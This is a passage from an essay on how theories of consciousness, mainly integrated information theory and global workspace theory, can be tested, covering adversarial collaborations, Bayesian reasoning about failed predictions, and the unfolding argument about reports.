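Under INTREPID's rules, both laboratories and the leading proponents of all three theories must agree to any change to the plan, and the researchers must record the reason for it. A similar rule might have settled Cogitate's dispute about electrodes before anyone saw the results.

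INTREPID has been slow too. Planning began in 2020, and the researchers expected results from the blind-spot experiment by the end of 2025 but don't seem to have published them yet.

### Experiments on animals and arguments about theory

Supporters of both theories say they are looking to animal experiments. An ongoing collaboration is repeating the Cogitate task in monkeys, with more electrodes and recordings from single neurons. This could answer IIT proponents' objection about coverage and Dehaene's about mixed signals. Gibbons and colleagues' planned interventions in mice and macaques could also show whether changing prefrontal activity affects perception, which Cogitate's recordings couldn't show. Neither project seems to have published results that compare the theories.

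McQueen and Müller propose a way for a theory's advocate and a critic to work together on disputes that need argument more than data.

1. They identify the theory's weak points and agree on what would change their minds.
2. The critic constructs the strongest version of the theory, and the advocate checks it.
3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate makes sure that they don't rest on misunderstandings.
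4. The advocate answers using only ideas that the theory's defenders have already published. They repeat the third and fourth steps as necessary.
5. Either the critic accepts that a new argument answers the objection, or the advocate accepts that the theory needs revision.

McQueen and Müller have tried adversarial collaboration themselves, with Ian Durham as a neutral mediator. McQueen defended a proposal that uses IIT to explain how consciousness might affect quantum systems, and Müller challenged it. They found that the proposal's equations needed surprisingly many extra terms for different kinds of experience to have different effects.

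A weakness of the template is that the collaborators publish only if they produce a new argument or a revision, so a theory that easily survived every objection would go unreported. This bias is the reverse of the one in the ConTraSt survey, where experiments rarely challenged the theories.

The template could still be useful for IIT and GNWT, especially before an experiment. Cogitate's theorists agreed on what each theory predicted, but not on whether those predictions followed from the theory's central claim. A critic of IIT could have worked with Tononi on whether a grid-like cortex implies lasting synchrony, and in which frequency range. Before any recordings were made, a critic of GNWT could have asked Dehaene to say whether a workspace must ignite when a picture disappears, even if the person's attention has moved elsewhere.

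## Can a failed prediction about brain location refute the theory behind it?

Suppose the two camps had settled every detail of the Cogitate experiment in advance. A failed prediction would still not have told them which of their beliefs was false, because neither theory implies anything about electrodes by itself. To get a prediction, a theorist has to combine the theory's core, which is its central claim about what consciousness is, with auxiliary assumptions about neurons, anatomy and measurement. If *C* is the core, *A* the auxiliary assumptions and *P* the prediction, the reasoning after a failure is:

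$$(C \text{ and } A) \Rightarrow P, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{not } P \Rightarrow (\text{not } C) \text{ or } (\text{not } A)$$

If a prediction about brain location fails, at least one of the claims used to derive it is false, but it could be the theory or any of the other assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

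Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers found a planet straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. The two failed predictions looked much the same, so astronomers could not have told from them alone whether to give up the theory or another assumption. When Uranus strayed, they gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They looked for another planet to explain Mercury's orbit too, but never found one. Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained that orbit, and Newton's theory turned out to be at fault.

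### From phi to an electrode

The table shows how IIT's proponents get from the core of their theory to the failed prediction of lasting synchrony between early visual areas and the areas that respond to faces or objects.

| Step | Claim | What a theorist has to assume to get there |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Consciousness is integrated information | |
| Mathematics | Phi measures integrated information | The current formula is the right one |
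| Anatomy | Posterior cortex has the highest phi | Its grid-like wiring produces high phi, and adding prefrontal neurons would lower it |
| Experience | While someone sees a face, a causal structure joins the face areas to early visual areas | The person experiences the face for as long as it is on the screen |
| Physiology | Those areas stay synchronised | Neurons that form a causal whole keep a steady rhythm together, at a frequency researchers can record |
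| Measurement | Pairwise phase consistency stays high until the face disappears | There are enough electrodes in the right places |

The physiological step, from phi to synchrony, looks especially weak. Phi depends on how neurons could affect one another, whereas synchrony describes their actual activity. Two areas could influence each other strongly without a steady rhythm, or share a rhythm only because a third area drives both.

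GNWT needs a similar chain of assumptions to predict a second ignition when a picture disappears. These are that broadcasting depends on neurons with long axons, that the prefrontal cortex is a necessary hub for them, and that the person notices the picture has gone.

When a prediction depends on many assumptions, at least one may well be false even if each is plausible. If a prediction needs six independent assumptions and each is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all six are true is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

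### How much of the blame should the core take?

When a prediction fails, we can use probability theory to work out where the fault probably lies, even though logic alone can't settle it. Suppose someone thinks that a theory's core is 60% likely to be true, that the auxiliary assumptions, taken together, are 50% likely to be true, and that the two are independent. If both are true, the prediction will fail only 5% of the time, because of bad luck or noise. If either is false, the theory doesn't help predict the result, and the prediction will fail half the time.

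| Core | Auxiliary | Probability beforehand | Probability of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| True | False | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| False | True | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| False | False | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.365, which is the overall probability that the prediction fails. If it does fail, the new probabilities are:

$$P(\text{core} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.015 + 0.150}{0.365} \approx 0.45, \qquad P(\text{auxiliary} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.015 + 0.100}{0.365} \approx 0.32$$

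The failed prediction makes both the core theory and the auxiliary assumption less likely, and the probability of the core falls from 0.60 to 0.45. A committed theorist who starts at 0.90 for the core, and otherwise agrees about everything, ends at about 0.83 for the core and 0.16 for the auxiliary. A sceptic who starts at 0.20 for the core ends at about 0.12 for the core and 0.45 for the auxiliary. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, even though the theorist puts nearly all the blame on the auxiliary and the sceptic barely changes their mind about it.

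A theorist who blames the electrodes is therefore not necessarily being evasive. But the calculation takes the 90% for granted, and a theorist needs a good reason to be that confident in the first place. It also implies that the theorist's confidence should fall sharply under some conditions:

| What happens | Committed theorist's confidence in the core, starting from 0.90 |
|---|---|
| One prediction fails, with an auxiliary that is 50% likely | 0.83 |
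| The same prediction fails again and again, with the same auxiliary | Never below 0.82 |
| Four predictions fail, each with a different, independent auxiliary that is 50% likely | 0.45 |
| One prediction fails, with an auxiliary that is 95% likely | 0.57 |

Repeating an experiment achieves very little if it relies on the same doubtful assumption, because each new failure only makes it clearer that the assumption is false. It is much more informative to test the assumption separately, or to test the theory in ways that depend on different assumptions.

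One reason to take the older evidence seriously alongside Cogitate is that its findings rest on different assumptions. The case against a necessary role for the prefrontal cortex depends on what scalp electrodes can detect in dreamers, whether ketamine patients were dreaming, and how completely surgeons removed Patient A's frontal lobes. Any of these assumptions might be wrong, but a defender of GNWT who explains away each result separately needs all the explanations to be right.

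### Scoring theories by the odds they gave

One problem with this reasoning is that theorists rarely write down their probabilities before an experiment. In *Accelerating scientific progress through Bayesian adversarial collaboration* (2023), Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston propose that collaborations compare theories by how probable each theory made the data. INTREPID will score its experiments this way, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*.

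An invented example shows how the comparison works. Before an experiment on the blind spot, two theories might give these probabilities:

| Result | Theory X | Theory Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large distortion | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 to 1 for X |
| Small distortion | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 to 1 for X |
| No distortion | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 to 1 for Y |

If people's judgements turn out to be accurate, anyone who thought the theories equally likely should favour Y by seven to one, whereas a small distortion would leave the odds close to even. A collaboration that records only passes and failures can't distinguish these cases, and it might count a small distortion as a success for X even though Y predicted it nearly as strongly.

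Chis-Ciure notes that Corcoran and colleagues treat precise predictions as riskier, but as stronger evidence for a theory when they succeed. Under this method, if a theorist gave each of the three results a probability of one in three, the theory would lose little support whatever happened, but would also gain little.

Some theorists have a good reason to hedge, however. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one of INTREPID's experiments, points out that each experiment tends to test one theory more directly than the others. Supporters of the other theories have to add auxiliary assumptions to get any prediction, so they have little confidence in it. Their theories will then score close to neutral, which is appropriate because the experiment wasn't really a test of them.

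The scores don't solve the Duhem–Quine problem, because each one applies to a theory's core and its auxiliary assumptions together. Corcoran and colleagues accept that a theorist can rationally attribute a surprising result to mitigating factors. Multiplying the ratios from several experiments is correct only if the results are independent given each theory, which they aren't if the experiments depend on the same doubtful assumption.

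### Normal revision or evasion?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are usually right to protect the core of a theory. On his account, they respond to failed predictions by changing the auxiliary assumptions around the core. He called these assumptions the protective belt, and the resulting series of theories a research programme.

Lakatos calls a research programme progressive if its revisions generate new predictions and at least some of them turn out to be true. He calls it degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures. Proposing the existence of Neptune was a progressive revision, because astronomers predicted where the planet would be and found it there. In Lakatos's view, even a degenerating programme survives until a better one replaces it, so no single experiment can end it.

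In *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, Negro (2024) applies the distinction between core and belt to both theories. The core of IIT consists of its axioms, the physical requirements that follow from them, and the claim that consciousness is integrated information. The formula for phi is in the belt, because it has changed between versions of the theory while the core stayed the same. The claim about posterior cortex is further out, because it depends on both the formula and facts about anatomy. The core of GNWT is the claim that information becomes conscious through broadcasting. The claim that neurons with long axons do the broadcasting is in its belt, and the claim that the prefrontal cortex is necessary depends on where those neurons are.

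Negro argues that a prediction bears less on a theory the further it is from the theory's core claims. By this standard, a failed prediction about brain location is only weak evidence against the core claims of IIT or GNWT. Defenders of IIT could place the substrate of consciousness in another part of the brain and still hold that consciousness is integrated information, and defenders of GNWT could do the same with the workspace.

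If a failed prediction about brain location does little to refute a theory's core claim, a successful one also does little to support it. The dispute over anatomy therefore matters less than it first appears. Researchers could find out exactly which parts of the cortex consciousness depends on and still not know whether to explain it by causal structure, as integrated information theory does, or by broadcasting, as global workspace theory does.

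The replies to Cogitate could turn out to be progressive or degenerating in Lakatos's sense. IIT's proponents suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, which will be a progressive change if they name a frequency range and find lasting synchrony there in new data. Dehaene suggested that people had stopped attending to the pictures, and proposed experiments that could show this. Neither idea has yet led to a published success, so it is too early to tell whether the replies are progressive. Lakatos sets no deadline for such a success, which is the main weakness of his account as a guide to what to believe now.

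In October 2026, *Neuron* published *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* by Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, whose group asked the apparently vegetative woman to imagine playing tennis. According to Highfield (2026) in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, they argue that the principles behind such theories are so abstract that they can fit almost any result. They say negative findings are treated as problems of implementation, and the predictions quietly change. They describe the theories' core claims as often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively".

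Goodale and Owen point out that the tennis experiment came from a practical question about whether a scan could reveal awareness that bedside tests miss, not from a grand theory. They want researchers to concentrate on collecting solid data and build new theories from it.

Their complaint has some historical support. *Consciousness science undetermined* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2019) quotes a summary of research by Michel, who found that scientists in the nineteenth century already disagreed about the physical basis of consciousness. Michel attributes the disagreement to evidence that doesn't determine which theory is right, so supporters can preserve their theories "come what may".

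The usual reply is that it is normal to revise a theory in light of new evidence. Kirkeby-Hinrup and colleagues made this point in 2025, before Goodale and Owen's paper, when they warned that expensive collaborations might not eliminate any theories. Highfield also mentions the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that Cogitate was worthwhile because it sharpened the theories.

Both sides are partly right. Scientists normally revise theories, but they also abandon those whose revisions prove fruitless, and supporters of IIT and GNWT haven't said what would make them abandon theirs. IIT's formula is extremely precise, so "vague" is the wrong criticism, but nobody can apply the formula to a brain. Grand theories have also had some practical use, since Tononi's work helped inspire the perturbational complexity index (PCI).

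### Which successes count as predictions?

Goodale and Owen's complaint would be weaker if the theories had a record of predicting things nobody expected. To judge that record, we have to separate predictions from explanations that theorists fitted to facts they already knew. Negro illustrates the difference with an image from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which one archer hits the bullseye and another shoots at a blank wall and then draws a target around the arrow.

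A fact can support a theory even if it was known before the theory was proposed. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein explained it, but it still supported general relativity because he hadn't designed the theory to explain it. So we need to know which facts the theorists were trying to explain when they developed their theories.

By this test, the same fact can support one theory and not another. People can lose the cerebellum and remain conscious. Tononi and his colleagues often present this as something a theory of consciousness has to explain, and it helped motivate IIT, so explaining it gives IIT little support. Recurrent processing theory wasn't designed with the cerebellum in mind, but it explains this easily, because it requires feedback for consciousness and signals in the cerebellum mostly travel in one direction.

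The PCI is a harder case. Mashour and colleagues say that GNWT predicts the difference between conscious and unconscious brains. A rival theory had predicted the finding first, so some followers of Lakatos would deny GNWT any credit. That seems too strict, since a result can support a theory no matter which camp thought of the experiment. A better reason for caution is that supporters of GNWT explained the result after seeing it, and nobody knows how confidently they would have predicted it.

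### How far a success reaches

Chis-Ciure proposes the Reach Principle to stop theorists from crediting successes to the whole theory while blaming failures on the equipment. Under this principle, a successful prediction supports a claim only if its failure would have counted against that claim, or against one at least as deep in the theory, and if the theorists said so before the results came in.

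Suppose two theorists have the same theory, prediction and analysis. The first will count a success in favour of the theory's account of the brain and a failure against it. The second will count a success in favour of the theory's core but blame a failure on the measuring technique. Under the Reach Principle, the first theorist may claim a success as support for the account of the brain. The second may claim only that the technique performed as expected, because a failure would not have counted against the core.

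The principle follows partly from probability theory. Someone who starts out 60% confident in a core ends at about 45% if the prediction in the worked example fails and 69% if it succeeds. Weighted by how likely each result is, these average out to the starting point:

$$0.365 \times 0.45 + 0.635 \times 0.69 \approx 0.60$$

If a theorist insists that a failed prediction would leave confidence in the theory's core at exactly 60%, then a successful prediction must leave it at 60% too. One result can raise confidence in the core only if another possible result would lower it.

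To apply the principle, researchers would use a new version of the Measure Centrality Index. Chis-Ciure, Melloni and Northoff introduced the index in 2024 to rank measurements by how much of a theory would have to change if a prediction failed. At one end are measurements that are irrelevant to the theory, and at the other are ones whose failure would strike its core. The new version is a table that theorists fill in before the experiment. It lists every possible result, what that result would count against, and what the theorists have agreed to change. For a repeat of the synchrony test, part of it might look like this:

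| Result | What it counts against | What IIT's proponents agree to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting synchrony in the agreed frequency range | Nothing in IIT | Nothing |
| No lasting synchrony, with at least the agreed number of electrodes | The claim that synchrony binds posterior areas together | Withdraw the claim, or name a new range and test it on new data |
| Too few electrodes | Nothing | Repeat the experiment |

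With this table on record, a success would support only the claim about synchrony. It would not show that consciousness is integrated information.

Cogitate's theorists agreed on what would count as passing and failing, but not on which parts of each theory a result would affect. Chis-Ciure concludes that the failure to find the synchrony IIT predicted counts at most against IIT's account of how the brain implements consciousness. If IIT's proponents are right that there were too few electrodes, it doesn't count against that account either. But if the prediction had succeeded, its proponents could have claimed support for the whole theory without contradicting anything in the agreed documents.

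Theorists can revise a theory after a prediction fails, but the revised version is a new theory. It keeps only the support for the parts that haven't changed, and the failure still counts against the old version. If IIT's proponents move their prediction to a lower frequency, the new prediction will need support from a new experiment.

Chis-Ciure also says that a decisive test would require the theorists to agree, before the experiment, on every response they would allow themselves after a failure. Each response would have to give up the claim being tested or narrow it. No such agreement exists for the core of IIT or GNWT. But GNWT's supporters could make one about the prefrontal cortex. For example, they could agree to drop the claim that it is necessary for consciousness if a person without a functioning prefrontal cortex reported a vivid experience.

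### Objections to the Reach Principle

In the worked example, the failed prediction lowers the committed theorist's confidence in the auxiliary from 0.50 to 0.16, but lowers confidence in the core only from 0.90 to 0.83. One objection is that if such unequal blame is rational, it seems wrong to require that successes and failures reach equally far into the theory. Chis-Ciure replies that the principle allows unequal blame. It requires only that some possible result would count against the core, as the failed prediction does in the example.

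This reply creates another problem, because theorists could satisfy the principle too easily. They could agree that a failure would count very slightly against the core, and then announce a success as support for the core. Chis-Ciure accepts that the principle governs which claims a result may support, not how strongly it supports them. That leaves a large loophole, since people will read in a headline that an experiment supports a theory, but not that the support is tiny. Combining the principle with Bayesian scores would help, because the scores measure how strong the support is.

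The table also requires the theorists to agree on which of their commitments are more fundamental. This may be hard, since the Cogitate camps left it unclear even whether the synchrony prediction was limited to the gamma range. But such a dispute is much easier to resolve before the results are known than afterward.

Computer analysis of a theory's structure also can't settle how central a prediction is to the theory. Negro and colleagues (2026) draw prediction maps, networks that link a theory's claims to the predictions they support. They score each prediction with measures such as PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that scores a page higher when important pages link to it. Chis-Ciure reports that in their map of IIT, lasting posterior synchrony has the highest PageRank of any prediction about the brain, at 0.049. But Negro had earlier judged the same prediction to be quite peripheral,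 because it depends on so many auxiliary assumptions.

A prediction can be central to a theory without its failure refuting the theory. It scores highly on PageRank when many important claims lead to it. If it fails, a theorist can blame any of those claims. Prediction maps help researchers choose what to test, but they can't show what a result supports, because they leave out how probable the claims are and how the theorists have agreed to interpret the result.

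### When rival theories make the same prediction

It can be hard to tell which part of a theory a failed prediction counts against. Evidence can also fail to distinguish between theories because they predict the same thing. Recurrent processing theory shares much of IIT's prediction about the back of the cortex, and some higher-order theories share GNWT's prediction about the prefrontal cortex.

Suppose IIT and recurrent processing theory each give an 80% chance of finding lasting activity in visual cortex, and GNWT gives 20%. If researchers find it, the result favors IIT over GNWT by four to one but doesn't favor IIT over recurrent processing theory.

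Negro compares Cogitate's decoding test with a test of Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the 0.87 expected under Newton's theory. During an eclipse in 1919, two expeditions measured 1.98 ± 0.18 and 1.61 ± 0.45, which would have been unlikely if Newton had been right. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would probably pass when true and probably fail when false. The decoding test wasn't severe, because classifiers would probably have found information about a picture in visual cortex even if IIT were false.

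Negro still sees some value in the experiment because it challenged both theories. When several theories make the same prediction, its failure is a problem for each of them, even if its success would not have been informative. In Cogitate, prefrontal activity carried no detectable information about which individual picture people were seeing, and information about orientation appeared only with MEG. These results challenge both GNWT and the higher-order theories that share its prediction.

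An audit published in October 2026 suggests that the overlap is widespread. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) examined 12 accounts of consciousness for commitments about ten measurable things. Ten of the accounts concern what makes a particular content conscious, and the other two concern how consciousness evolved. Six of those ten accounts make explicit predictions about the cortical activity that accompanies conscious access, and the auditors inferred such predictions for three more.

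Other measurements have almost no predictions about them. Only one of the ten accounts explicitly predicts how consciousness depends on the number of actions competing for control of the body. For IIT, the audit found commitments about just two of the ten measurements, activity in the cortex and the structure of experience. For GNWT, it found commitments about activity in the cortex and people's ability to judge their own perception, and a possible commitment that emotional value makes no difference. The two theories overlap only on activity in the cortex, which helps explain why their dispute has focused so much on places in the brain.

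Experiments have been similarly narrow. Of the 45 theory-related experiments in the audit's main sample, 32 used emotionally neutral visual stimuli and none used emotional stimuli. A looser definition of a relevant experiment would add a few that did.

The audit has weaknesses. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige chose the theories and experiments themselves, so the numbers don't describe the whole field. They agreed on 115 of the 120 classifications before discussing them, but the second coder was a co-author who knew the manuscript. Three of the ten measurements also come from their own framework. In the independent ConTraSt scheme, each of the 12 categories had a commitment from at least one theory. Some of the gaps may therefore exist only because of how the authors divided up the subject.

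They also distinguish a gap in the theories' predictions from a disagreement between them. If no theory predicts anything about competing actions, an experiment on those actions might reveal something new, but it can't count against any theory. Two theories disagree when they predict different results for the same measurement, as IIT and GNWT do for the prefrontal cortex, and researchers need such a measurement to choose between them.

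One prediction of IIT would qualify. IIT implies that silent neurons contribute to an experience only if they are able to fire. So if researchers disabled a group of neurons that were already silent, the experience could change even though every other neuron kept firing as before. Negro knows of no other neuroscientific theory that implies this. The prediction is also closer to the core of IIT than any prediction about location, because it follows from the idea that consciousness depends on what a system can do to itself.

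But some critics doubt that anyone can test it. A person would have to report the change, by speaking or pressing a button, and reports depend on which neurons fire. If disabling the silent neurons left all other activity the same, the person would give the same report whether or not the experience had changed.

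## Can evidence that rests on reports separate the theories at all?

Some researchers think the problem that reports pose for the silent-neuron experiment affects every test of IIT, and perhaps of every theory of consciousness. Most of what researchers know about other people's experiences comes from reports or from markers calibrated on reports. If two theories predict different experiences but always predict the same reports, more electrodes and stricter rules won't show which theory is right.

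### The unfolding argument

*The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) turns this difficulty into a four-premise argument against IIT, recurrent processing theory and any other theory that identifies consciousness with a particular causal structure.

1. Science relies on physical measurements, and in consciousness research those measurements depend on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback loops, there is a feedforward network that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
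3. No experiment can tell apart two systems with the same inputs and outputs, unless it measures their internal workings.
4. Researchers can't assume in advance that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the brain and consciousness are related.

The second premise is a mathematical result, and a small example shows why it holds. The example starts with four neurons that send signals to one another in loops and update once per step. We can remove the loops by making a new copy of the four neurons, called a layer, for every step and connecting each layer to the next instead of back to itself. Ten steps require eleven layers, or 44 neurons. Each layer does what the original network does at that step, so the outputs are the same. But later layers have no influence on earlier ones, so phi is zero.

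*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any length of time fixed in advance, every looped network has a feedforward twin that matches it for that long and has a phi of zero. The match ends when the twin's layers run out. If the brain's 86 billion neurons updated once a millisecond, a twin that lasted an hour would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ neurons. Nobody could build it, but every experiment ends, so a large enough twin could in principle match the brain throughout any experiment. The time limit therefore does little to protect IIT.

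Doerig and colleagues also give a less extravagant example. Suppose a surgeon replaces the looped circuits that process sound in someone's brain with a feedforward implant that receives and sends exactly the same signals. The rest of the brain works as before, so the patient still describes sounds in the same way. If IIT implies that the patient's experience of sound has changed, no hearing test could confirm the change.

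The argument also works in the other direction. Doerig and colleagues describe adding a device with very high phi to a feedforward network, followed by a second device that undoes the first one's effect on the signal. The network's outputs stay the same, but its phi can be as high as the designer likes.

They conclude that supporters of theories like IIT face a choice. If supporters accept that a feedforward twin could be conscious, their theory is false, because under the theory, consciousness requires loops. If they deny it, no experiment can check their claim. Tononi and Koch had already denied it in *Consciousness* (2014), where they accepted that feedforward twins exist for computations of limited length and wrote that a twin of the human brain would be a "perfect" zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing.

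Doerig and colleagues think the argument doesn't apply to global workspace theory, because a feedforward network can also broadcast. Each layer copies a content to the next, and other processors can read it from any layer. But they add that the argument would apply if loops were essential to the theory. This matters for GNWT because ignition is self-sustaining feedback. GNWT avoids the argument only if this feedback is just how brains happen to broadcast, and consciousness consists in the broadcasting.

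### Which premise is wrong?

Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun, two of whom are IIT researchers, argued in *A reply to "the unfolding argument"* (2020) for a science of consciousness that goes beyond behaviour and function. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) quotes a draft in which the three rewrite the third premise. They accept that inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish the two networks, but say that researchers can tell them apart by studying how reports relate to internal mechanisms.

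The original third premise already made an exception for internal measurements, so their real disagreement is with the fourth. They think researchers can learn from people which mechanisms accompany experience, then use those mechanisms to judge a system whose reports they have reason to doubt.

One study compared a looped network of four noisy units, with a phi of 0.28 bits, to a feedforward chain with the same input–output behaviour and a phi of zero. No number of behavioural trials could provide evidence about which was which, but internal recordings could. Recording a single unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units did so after about four trials. These recordings, however, show only which network has loops. To conclude that the looped network is the conscious one, we would already have to know that loops matter for consciousness.

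Studies of people provide some evidence that feedback loops matter to consciousness, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose people stop reporting a picture whenever researchers disrupt feedback in the visual cortex. The feedback may have been part of the experience, as IIT implies, or it may have performed a function that consciousness depends on, such as holding information long enough to use it. Doerig and colleagues favour the second kind of explanation. They suggest that brains have loops because feedforward networks usually need many more neurons to do the same work, and space in the skull is limited. If so, phi could be a good marker of consciousness in people without being consciousness itself.

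Researchers could separate these explanations only with a brain that performed the same functions without loops, but that brain would give the same reports whichever explanation was right. So rejecting the fourth premise lets IIT's supporters study human consciousness scientifically, but it doesn't let them show that consciousness is integrated information.

Tsuchiya and colleagues also have a better reply, which is that many scientific theories make some predictions nobody can test, and we should judge a theory by the ones we can. SelfAwarePatterns, who is otherwise unsympathetic to IIT, considers this their strongest point. With this reply, they can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion that a theory with an untestable claim about feedforward twins is outside science. IIT's predictions about lasting synchrony in people's brains were testable, and one of them failed.

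Negro replied in 2020 with two further objections. The first is that IIT isn't circular, because it starts from experience, which each of us knows about without consulting anyone's reports. This amounts to denying the first premise. The second is that falsifiability is not a good way to separate science from non-science, which is again an objection to the conclusion.

The first objection would be convincing if experience led only to IIT. But people can agree that their experience is unified and still disagree about whether a machine needs loops to have a unified experience. Even IIT's axioms are compatible with more than one formula for phi. Each person's experience gives them reason to believe that they are conscious, but little reason to deny that a feedforward twin is conscious too.

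Doerig and two of his co-authors went further in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022), arguing that IIT undermines itself. If a twin with no experience gives the same reports as a person, then experience makes no difference to what people report, and we have no reason to trust reports about experience, including those on which IIT bases its axioms.

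This goes too far, because in a human brain the causal structure that IIT identifies with experience helps to produce the person's reports, even if a different structure could produce the same reports in another system. Still, the twin would insist just as firmly that its experience was unified, and could write down the same six axioms, so their sincerity can't show anyone else which of the two is conscious.

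### Does the problem affect every theory?

Kleiner and Hoel (2020) argue in *Falsification and consciousness* that the unfolding argument is one case of a more general problem. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers compare the experience that the theory predicts from data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, with the experience that they infer from the system's reports or behaviour. The theory fails if the two don't match.

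Suppose that a person says "I see a cat", and that a theory correctly predicts from a brain scan that they are seeing one. Now replace the person with a system that gives the same report but has different internal workings, from which the theory predicts no experience at all. The report is the same, so researchers infer the same experience as before, and this time the prediction doesn't match. If *r* is the report, *i* and *i′* are the two sets of internal data, and the theory's predictions from them have no experience in common, then:

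$$\text{pred}(i) \cap \text{pred}(i') = \varnothing \quad \Rightarrow \quad \text{inf}(r) \notin \text{pred}(i) \ \text{ or } \ \text{inf}(r) \notin \text{pred}(i')$$

If the inference from the report is right, at least one prediction must be wrong, because one experience can't belong to two sets that don't overlap. Kleiner and Hoel prove that if internal data can vary independently of reports, a replacement of this kind exists for every possible report. In that case, either the theory is false or every inference from reports is mistaken. The replacement could be a conventional computer running a suitable program instead of a feedforward network, so the problem isn't limited to theories about loops.

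An obvious way to avoid this is to tie a theory's predictions to reports. For example, a theory could say that people are conscious of exactly what they can report. No replacement could then give the same reports and a different prediction. But no experiment could count against the theory either, because whatever people reported, the theory would predict that they were conscious of it. Kleiner and Hoel call this strict dependence, and say it arguably applies to global workspace theory. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that global accessibility is consciousness rather than a cause of it.

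| Claim | Can the prediction change while reports stay the same? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is integrated information | Yes | Some possible system gives the right reports and the wrong phi |
| Consciousness is whatever a person can report | No | No experiment could count against it |
| Every conscious content ignites the prefrontal cortex | Yes | Experiments can count against it, as Cogitate did |

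The table shows why the charge of strict dependence is only partly fair to GNWT. The theory's predictions about the prefrontal cortex can fail, and some have. A content can also be available for report without anyone reporting it, as when a paralysed patient hears a command. But the claim that being conscious of something is the same as having access to it looks more like a definition than a prediction. If an experiment showed that access works differently from how Dehaene thinks, supporters could still hold that access is consciousness.

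Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, defends theories that define consciousness by what a system does, and argues that no harmful replacements exist for a broad class of them. Hoel argues that a theory defended in this way has become trivial. Suppose a theory says that a program is conscious because it contains a workspace. The shortest program that gives the same outputs might not contain one. If the theory says that this shortest program isn't conscious, its prediction has changed while the reports have not. If it makes the same prediction for every program with those outputs, the workspace has no effect on its predictions.

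Other sciences mostly avoid this problem because they can independently measure the two things a theory connects. Kleiner and Hoel give the example of temperature. A physicist can estimate the average energy of the molecules in a gas, measure the gas with a thermometer, and check whether the two agree. Researchers have no such independent measure of experience. Reports and brain scans come from the same physical system, and researchers have to use one to interpret the other.

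### What room is left?

The proof assumes that a report justifies the same conclusion whatever produced it. The way we ordinarily treat reports suggests that this is wrong. If a loudspeaker plays a recording of someone saying "I'm in pain", we don't conclude that the loudspeaker is in pain, because we know how it produced the words. A feedforward twin is a harder case, because it could answer any question we asked. But we might still trust a person's report more than the twin's, since each of us knows that at least one human brain, our own, produces experience.

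Albantakis, who helped to develop the current version of IIT, holds in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) that researchers can validate theories only in healthy adults who can report their experiences. Once a theory has succeeded there, they can extend it to other systems.

Kleiner and Hoel object that this would make the behaviour of other animals irrelevant. If an octopus behaved as though it were in pain and a theory implied that it felt nothing, the behaviour would not count against the theory. They also doubt that studying only people would be enough, because researchers might be able to change a human brain, for example with magnetic pulses, without changing the person's reports. Disabling silent neurons would be one such experiment.

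These objections show that restricting tests to people has a drawback, but the restriction is probably worthwhile at first. We can treat human reports as the best evidence without treating animal behaviour as worthless. A change to the brain that affected experience but not anything the person reports or might later report would be undetectable under every theory, so it isn't a special problem for IIT.

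Kleiner and Hoel suggest a middle ground they call lenient dependency. A theory's predictions and people's reports would be connected, so that nobody could completely change one without affecting the other, but they could still disagree. Kleiner and Hoel knew of no theory or method that met this description. They also mention a more radical possibility, in which experience affects the brain in ways that physics alone would not predict. Researchers could then look for those effects directly.

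Hoel now thinks that theories based on continual learning could be the middle ground. A fixed network or a table of answers can copy what a system does at one time. But people learn, so their answers tomorrow depend on what happens to them today, and a fixed copy would soon stop matching them. Hoel concludes that such copies can't refute a theory that ties consciousness to learning, and that current large language models, which don't learn continually, are not conscious.

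Learning may not solve the problem. A table that listed a response to every possible *history* of questions could match a learning system for a limited time, just as a feedforward network can match a looped one. Hoel would need a reason to exclude such a table. He would also need to account for people with severe amnesia, who are conscious but form few lasting memories. He could perhaps count brief changes in the connections between neurons as learning.

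In human brains, IIT and GNWT may already come close to lenient dependency. The circuits each theory identifies with consciousness also help produce reports, so damaging them usually affects what people say. But the connection is loose enough that a prediction can fail. If someone without a prefrontal cortex described a sunset, the report would count against GNWT's claim about the brain, even though a feedforward twin could have given the same report.

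### Do the theories explain different things?

Even in people, the two theories may be trying to explain different things. Albantakis writes that IIT is mainly about what experience is like, whereas global workspace theory emphasises function and behaviour. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) cite a recent review that counted more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and warn that researchers may talk past one another. They recommend paying more attention to what experiences are like.

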